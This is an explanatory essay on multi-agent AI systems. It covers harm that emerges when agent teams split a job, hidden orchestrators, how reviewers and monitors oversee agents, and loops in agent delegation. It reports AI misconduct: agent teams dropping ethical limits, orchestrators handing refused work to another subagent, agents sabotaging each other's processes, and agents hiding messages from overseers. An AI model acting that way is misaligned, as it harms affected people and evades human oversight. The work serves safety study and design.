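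### Harm that nobody asked for

Unlike Hagag and colleagues' users, the department head in the salary review doesn't want to do harm. The unfair rises result from each agent doing its own part. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested situations closer to this, where nobody asked for harm but causing some would help meet a business goal.

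In ten of the twelve tasks, agents acted as a consulting firm. One client was a regional bank that wanted more profit, which a real lender had achieved through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, agents wrote software. One program had to choose which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents' consulting proposals scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point scale based on Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic trains Claude to follow. Single agents refused more often, which raised their scores, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. A language model scored the proposals. People who rated 74 of them without knowing their origin found the same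 gap, although their scores agreed only moderately with the model's.

Shen and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that subagents reasoned about their narrow parts and dropped ethical limits that applied to the whole job. Refusals often failed to stop the work. When one consulting agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, describe similar failures in two agent frameworks. In one, the orchestrator recognised the harm in its own plan, but a subagent that lacked the context did the work anyway. In the other, a subagent with the full context refused, so the orchestrator gave the job to another subagent, which completed it. Unless the software stops the whole job after a refusal, or at least asks a person, extra agents add no protection and make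 it more likely that one will comply.

Shen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so their results don't show how often teams cause harm in ordinary work. They also don't claim that every model has this gap, and Opus 4.1 is no longer a leading model. But training a model to refuse openly harmful requests may do little to prevent harm that appears only when someone puts the parts together.

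### Orchestrators that workers can't see

Some systems also hide the orchestrator from the agents it directs. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested whether this changes the agents' behaviour, using 365 runs with five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each. Each group had a known leader, no leader, or a hidden coordinator that edited the discussion and sent it out as a change in team policy. Some groups in each arrangement also received a long list of ethical principles.

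In 180 runs, the agents faced increasingly coercive demands in an imaginary shared residence. They could speak to the group, whisper to one another or write private notes that only the researcher read. Fukui's main measure was a "dissociation index":

$$D = z(m) + z(p) - z(s)$$

Here $m$ is the share of an agent group's actions that were private notes, $p$ counts protective words and $s$ counts sexual words. Each $z$ is the distance from the average of all runs, measured in standard deviations. Among groups with the ethical principles, those with a hidden coordinator averaged 0.65 and those with a known leader averaged −0.34, a large difference.

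"Dissociation" is a strong name for what this index measures. Fukui also calculated a second index that reverses the signs of $z(p)$ and $z(s)$, so the average of the two indices is $z(m)$. Groups with a hidden coordinator and ethical principles scored 0.65 on the dissociation index and 1.08 on the second, which makes $z(m)$ about 0.87. The word counts lowered their dissociation score slightly, so private notes account for all of its rise above the average.

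The coordinator may have written more private notes simply because it was told that the other agents couldn't see its statements directly. Private notes made up 43.7% of its actions, compared with 21.5% for known leaders. But the workers had no such instruction, and their share was also higher, at 11.2% compared with 5.4% under a known leader. Hiding the coordinator may therefore have had some effect on them, but this measure isn't enough to establish what kind.

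In the other 185 runs, the agents reviewed a software specification. In 125 of them, the specification had three planted problems, including covert tracking of employees, and every group found at least one. Fukui concludes that tests of output alone can miss changes inside a group. But the scoring counted keywords, which also appeared in all 60 reviews of a version without the planted problems. The agents also worked from the full specification, so this part of the study doesn't test whether agents miss harm when they see only part of the task.

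Fukui registered the hypotheses before the analysis but after finishing the first set of runs. The largest effect, the gap in private notes between the hidden coordinator and its workers, wasn't among them. The study used one model and keyword measures, so it is weak evidence that hidden orchestrators are dangerous. Its more useful, practical point is that an overseer who wants to know what happens between agents needs access to their private text as well as their final output.

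### Who should see the whole job

The orchestrator is the obvious agent to check for harm, because it reads the request before any subagent starts and can stop the job at no extra cost. But as an orchestrator, GPT-4o often let through requests that it refused when working alone. An orchestrator also can't judge what its subagents never report, such as a suspicious email or a history of sick leave.

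A separate reviewer isn't responsible for finishing the task, but it has to be told to check for harm. Hagag and colleagues' coding chain included a specialist that reviewed whether the program was correct, and that chain completed harmful tasks more often than any other arrangement. Shen and colleagues also found that simple forms of review didn't close the ethics gap between teams and single agents.

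What a reviewer can see matters as much as its instructions. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a lead agent and 999 helpers used a shared database to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor later reviewed every action. A check on single commands can block a dangerous one immediately, but like a browser specialist, it can miss harm when each command looks harmless. Finding harm that builds up across many agents requires a reviewer that reads their actions together.

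Another option is to have the model that did the work check it for misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation after it responds and assign a priority for human review. With Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation, and it doesn't expose the secrets to another reader. But a payroll agent that assessed itself would still have no access to the ratings.

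A person with complete logs could combine all the information in them, and has the authority to stop a project. But the 1,000 agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem wrote about 2 billion tokens in 28.7 hours. At 250 words a minute, one person would need roughly 50 working years to read that much. People therefore need software to choose what they read, and that software must have access to enough of the logs to choose well. Even with complete logs, people may miss messages that agents have hidden in ordinary-looking text.

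### The overseer as a store of secrets

A reviewer can notice the unfair rises only by seeing sick leave, ratings and proposed salaries together. Need-to-know rules separate these facts because someone who has all three can also learn private things that no single record reveals. If the rules stop every agent from combining the facts, no agent can notice the harm.

A reviewer that reads everything is therefore the most valuable target in the system. It also reads text from many people, any of whom could have planted an instruction. If it can send email or query databases, it has the combination of access and tools that the attacks in OMNI-LEAK exploited. Its logs may also hold copies of secrets that the rest of the design keeps separate.

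Labels don't remove the conflict, because under the rule in FIDES, only people cleared for everything the reviewer has read may read what it writes. Without declassification, the reviewer can't even tell the orchestrator to stop. The company could let it reply only "continue", "stop" or "ask a person", which reveals at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, per review. If the reviewer has no tools and no memory of earlier reviews, a planted instruction can still make it approve a bad decision, but the reviewer has little means of passing on a salary. The company has to limit the total revealed across all reviews, as with the payroll agent's yes-or-no answers.

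The reviewer may not need every record either. It could start with the request, the pay rules and the briefs. Ordinary software could then calculate the average rise for people who had been ill and for everyone else, and give the reviewer both averages instead of the twelve medical histories. This works less well in small groups, because if only one person had been ill, the average for that group would be that person's rise.

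For the salary review, the safest overseer is probably someone in the personnel department who is already allowed to read pay, ratings and sickness records. The software could send that person the comparison and the proposed rises before the department head approves them. No one new would gain access to the records, but the personnel officer would have to check the comparison every year, because no agent below has enough information to detect when a case needs review.

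## Whether a hierarchy prevents endless loops

A personnel officer can check the proposed rises only if the agents finish proposing them. There is a simple argument that a hierarchy guarantees this. Each time an agent delegates, the software starts a new subagent. If $t(x)$ is the time at which agent $x$ started, then every delegation from $a$ to $b$ has

$$t(a) < t(b)$$

If agents delegate only downward, a chain of delegations from $a$ back to $a$ would require $t(a) < t(a)$, which is impossible. No agent can therefore delegate to its own ancestor, so the payroll agent can't hand the salary review back to the orchestrator.

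The argument is correct, but it rules out only circles in the delegation tree, and a job can run for ever without one.

### Four ways to run for ever

The tree can keep growing without any agent doing any work. An agent might pass its whole task to a new subagent, which passes it to another, and so on. This chain contains no cycle, because every agent in it is new.

A single agent can also get stuck in a loop on its own. If the payroll agent misspells a field name, gets an error and sends the same query again, it can repeat this indefinitely without starting any subagents.

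A hierarchy can still loop, because a parent can reissue a failed task. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments, an orchestrator kept sending requests that a website blocked. Need-to-know memory makes such repetition harder for subagents to notice, because each new one starts with a fresh context and can't tell that others have already failed at the same task.

Two branches of a hierarchy can form a loop through shared memory. Suppose the employees due a rise earn $650,000 in total, the budget for rises is $18,000, and the company has just set a minimum rise of 3%. The orchestrator starts two checking agents that can both edit the proposed salaries. The minimum agent raises everyone to 3%, which costs $19,500. The budget agent then cuts every rise to about 2.8% to stay within the budget, and the minimum agent restores them to 3%.

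```
Delegation tree                           Information-flow graph

          Orchestrator                           Orchestrator
           |        |                             ^        ^
           v        v                             v        v
   Budget agent   Minimum agent           Budget agent   Minimum agent

^        ^

v        v

Proposed salaries
```

The information-flow graph has several cycles, even though the delegation tree has none. Every subagent that returns a report creates a two-way link with its parent, which makes endless retries possible. The memory entry shared by the two checking agents adds a cycle that bypasses the orchestrator. Neither agent has the other's rule, so each treats the other's edit as a mistake to correct.

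Anthropic calls this a reactive loop. Locks and version checks prevent agents from overwriting each other by accident, but they don't help here, because each agent reads the latest figures and makes a valid change. The earlier access rules, under which only the orchestrator may write proposed salaries, would break this loop. But giving each entry one writer doesn't prevent every loop. If the two agents wrote objections in separate entries and read each other's, the loop would remain.

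Conflicts like this also occur between agents with no orchestrator. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the others' processes. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent forcing the others out or were still unsettled at the four-hour limit.

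### Depth limits

The usual way to stop a tree of agents from growing downward is to limit its depth. In June, when Anthropic (2026) first let Claude Code's subagents start their own subagents, it capped the chains at five levels. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reports that a July update turned nesting off by default and limited the number of subagents running at once to 20.

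Nesting has since returned with a lower limit. As of November 2026, Anthropic's product documentation, *Create custom subagents*, gives a default limit of three layers below the main conversation, and users can change this limit. Agents in the bottom layer don't have the tool that starts subagents, so they have to do their work themselves.

If every agent starts $b$ subagents down to layer $d$, the tree contains

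$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

agents, including the one at the top.

| Subagents per agent | Agents in three layers | Agents in five layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 63 |
| 4 | 85 | 1,365 |
| 10 | 1,111 | 111,111 |

A depth limit can guarantee that a job ends, but the job may still be unaffordable. In the earlier example of a research job, input for each subagent cost about $0.15. At that rate, a full tree with four subagents per agent would cost about $12 for three layers and $200 for five. With ten subagents per agent, five layers would cost about $16,000.

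A depth limit guarantees an end only if something also limits how many subagents each agent may start. Claude Code limits the number of subagents running at once to 20, but Anthropic sets no limit on the total over a session, so an orchestrator could keep starting them one at a time forever. OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal AI agents, combines a depth limit with a default limit of five active subagents per agent. Because that limit applies to each agent separately, two layers of subagents could have 30 running at once.

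If an agent keeps retrying after it reaches a limit, the retries form a new loop. Claude Code's error message at the 20-subagent limit includes an instruction not to retry. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026), Claude then does the work itself or asks the user to raise the setting.

### A shallow tree with 633 subagents

A shallow tree can become large. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 played Factorio, a game about building automated factories, for seven days. The main agent started 633 subagents directly below it, in 149 batches, with at most seven active at a time. Claude Code's default limits on depth and simultaneous subagents would have allowed all of them.

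The agents kept making progress and completed 24 of the game's 196 technologies, so this wasn't an endless loop. But neither limit could have distinguished this run from one in which an orchestrator sent out the same failing task 633 times.

Prime Agent also lets each agent message its parent, children and siblings. Messages wait in a queue until the recipient is active again. The delegation record is a tree, but any two siblings can form a cycle in the information-flow graph. If both answer every message, the exchange can continue indefinitely without adding an agent to the tree.

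Similarly, a Claude Code subagent with the messaging tool can contact other named agents, and a message to an agent that has finished resumes it. Resuming an agent this way skips the check on how many are running. However, Claude can't use a message to resume a subagent that a user has stopped.

### Making each agent keep some of the work

A depth limit does not distinguish useful nesting from useless nesting. LCM, the system that stores an agent's full history outside its context, instead requires a subagent that is starting another to describe the work it is handing over and the work it will still do itself. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the software rejects the request and tells it to do the task directly.

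Ehrlich and Blackman argue that LCM needs no depth limit because each delegation must reduce the agent's responsibility, so every chain has to end.

This would follow if the software measured the work. Suppose it assigned each task a size $\mu$, a whole number that can't fall below zero, and allowed a delegation only if

$$\mu(\text{subtask}) \leq \mu(\text{task}) - 1$$

A task of size 100 could then pass through at most 100 further levels. But LCM has only two descriptions in words. A subagent that has to draft a letter could keep "checking the final letter" and delegate "drafting the letter". The next subagent could do the same. Every agent in the chain would have named some work to keep, but the drafting task would never get smaller.

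Two of the rule's three exemptions, for the main agent and for read-only agents, are harmless. The main agent has no parent, so it can only come first in a chain, and read-only agents can't start subagents, so they can only come last.

The third exemption, for agents that split a job into parallel tasks, leaves a gap. LCM has a tool that starts a full subagent for every item in a list, and those subagents can use the same tool, so parallel tasks can create nested chains, although Ehrlich and Blackman say they don't. If each subagent passed on two copies of its own task, the twentieth level would contain more than a million agents, and the rule would never have applied.

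Ehrlich and Blackman acknowledge that such nesting is possible. They haven't seen it continue without end, and suggest that this is because each level handles a smaller unit, such as one code project and then one file within it. This is plausible, and the number of files does fall from level to level, but the software doesn't check that it falls.

There was also no runaway delegation in the evaluation, but OOLONG's counting tasks give an agent little reason to delegate through many levels. The rule probably prevents a common mistake, in which a subagent passes on its entire task by reflex, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will stop.

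A shared token budget would limit the number of subagents. If each subagent reads at least 6,000 tokens of instructions and the whole tree has a budget of 2 million tokens, the tree can contain at most 333 subagents, whatever the agents write about the work they are keeping.

### Loops in published code

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched real projects for what they call infinite agentic loops, in which the output of one step can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents, with no effective limit on the whole loop. Repeated searching and reading is normal for an agent, and is a failure only if the code lets it continue without limit.

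Their program, IAL-Scan, analyses source code without running it. It first translates code written for any of eight agent frameworks into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops, limits and data that grows. It then connects these in a graph, including links that a framework creates implicitly, such as the return of a tool's result to the model. Finally, it finds groups of steps that can lead back to themselves and checks whether a limit covers them.

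A ten-turn limit on an inner agent doesn't bound the job if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent. IAL-Scan also doesn't accept an exit that depends on the model, such as stopping once the model no longer requests a tool, because the model may never stop requesting one.

The program found 340 possible loops in 6,549 Python projects. GPT-5.5 classified most of them as harmless, which left 74. Hou and colleagues read the code for those and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the program had missed.

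| Pattern | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retries | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations among agents | 14 |
| Loops in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that trigger processing again | 7 |
| Feedback through a program that runs agents, delegation or an evaluator | 5 |

Retries and repeated tool calls make up nearly half of the failures, and both can happen with a single agent. Delegation appears only in the smallest group, so a ban on delegating upward would have prevented few of these loops.

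A customer service assistant published by NVIDIA, for example, has no limit on how many times it can retry a model call. If the model returns neither a tool call nor usable text, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" and calls the model again. Each attempt makes the context longer.

The 47 projects are less than 1% of those searched, but the true share is higher. Hou and colleagues found seven more failures by checking alerts from two other methods that prompt a language model to look for loops. IAL-Scan works only on Python code and has trouble with custom schedulers and with stopping rules that depend on outside data. It would probably miss the salary loop if the two checking agents ran as separate programs connected only by a database. Hou and colleagues also exclude loops that can be recognized only from the meaning of the text, such as two agents that keep rephrasing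 each other's answers.

However, a confirmed failure means that the code permits an endless loop, and Hou and colleagues didn't observe these projects running for ever. NVIDIA's assistant, for example, stops as soon as the model gives a usable answer, which may nearly always happen on the first or second attempt.

### Loops in running systems

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports loops observed in running agents. For two weeks, twenty researchers tested OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts, chat access and virtual computers. In one case study, a researcher tried four times to draw the agents Ash and Flux into a loop.

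The first attempt to create an endless loop failed. Ash had to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then told Ash to record the time of each check in the same file it was monitoring. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed wasted resources among the problems but left the existing scripts running.

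In the third attempt, the agents told each other about their projects, and Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of another copy of itself. It noticed the mistake after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

The fourth attempt succeeded. The researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also scheduled a task to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

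This loop ran for a long time but used few tokens. The single agent in the earlier worked example read 10.4 million tokens in one research job, and a budget of that size would last more than four years at Ash and Flux's rate. A time limit would have been far more useful than a token budget. The background scripts are harder to stop. They don't call a model, so neither a token budget nor a limit on the agent's turns affects them.

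Shapira and colleagues designed the case study after a false alarm. Two agents had seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages. Before deciding that agents are looping, an overseer therefore needs a log showing who sent each message.

Loops can also be fast. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

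The standard remedy is to make each program wait longer after every refusal. At 30 requests a second, one program needs about 22 hours to make 2.4 million requests. If it waited one second after the first refusal and doubled the wait each time, it would make 17 requests in those 22 hours.

A hierarchy could help with this kind of loop, because an orchestrator could give each agent a turn. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and how cooperative the model is. A limit built into the queue's software wouldn't depend on either.

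### Which bound stops which loop

| Bound | What it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per agent | An agent that repeats itself; a parent that reissues a task | A chain of new agents; an agent that others keep resuming |
| Depth | A chain of new agents | Retries; conversations between siblings |
| Total budget | Any loop that keeps calling a model | Slow loops, for a long time; background scripts |
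| Time | Any loop, if the software also ends background scripts and scheduled tasks | Fast loops, which can do a lot of damage before the deadline |
| No new findings | Agents that repeat or undo each other's work | Conversations that keep producing new text |

Limits on turns and depth together guarantee that a job ends, as long as agents can't restart one another. If each agent has ten turns and can start one subagent per turn, a tree with three layers below the main agent contains at most 1,111 agents, which make at most 11,110 model calls. Resuming agents weakens this guarantee. When a Claude Code subagent reaches its turn limit, the software marks its output as partial, and Claude can resume the subagent.

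The total budget has to cover the whole tree, or an agent could avoid its own limit by delegating. Prime Agent counts the combined usage of the main agent and all its descendants. In its unattended mode, it tests after every turn whether the task is finished, and limits on turns, tokens and time stop the run if the test never succeeds. Another mode ends when the agent marks its own goal as complete, a kind of exit that Hou and colleagues don't accept as a limit.

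A rule about new findings can stop a loop early, but whether it does depends on what the software counts as new. In the salary example, the total alternates between $19,500 and $18,000. Comparing each version with only the previous one would show a change every time, while comparing it with all earlier versions would reveal the loop on the third edit. Ash and Flux's conversation would be harder to catch, because it developed into a joint project to design a coordination protocol, and each message may well have contained something new.

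The salary assistant's limits can be strict because its job is small and predictable. The company could forbid subagents from delegating, allow each task two attempts, and set a total budget and a deadline of perhaps an hour.

It also has to decide what happens when the assistant reaches a limit. Anthropic recommends either passing the problem to a person or returning the best attempt with a warning. Here the problem should go to a person, because a 3% rise for everyone costs $1,500 more than the budget allows. The checking agents could never have agreed on a figure, and only someone with authority over the budget or the minimum rise can resolve the conflict.
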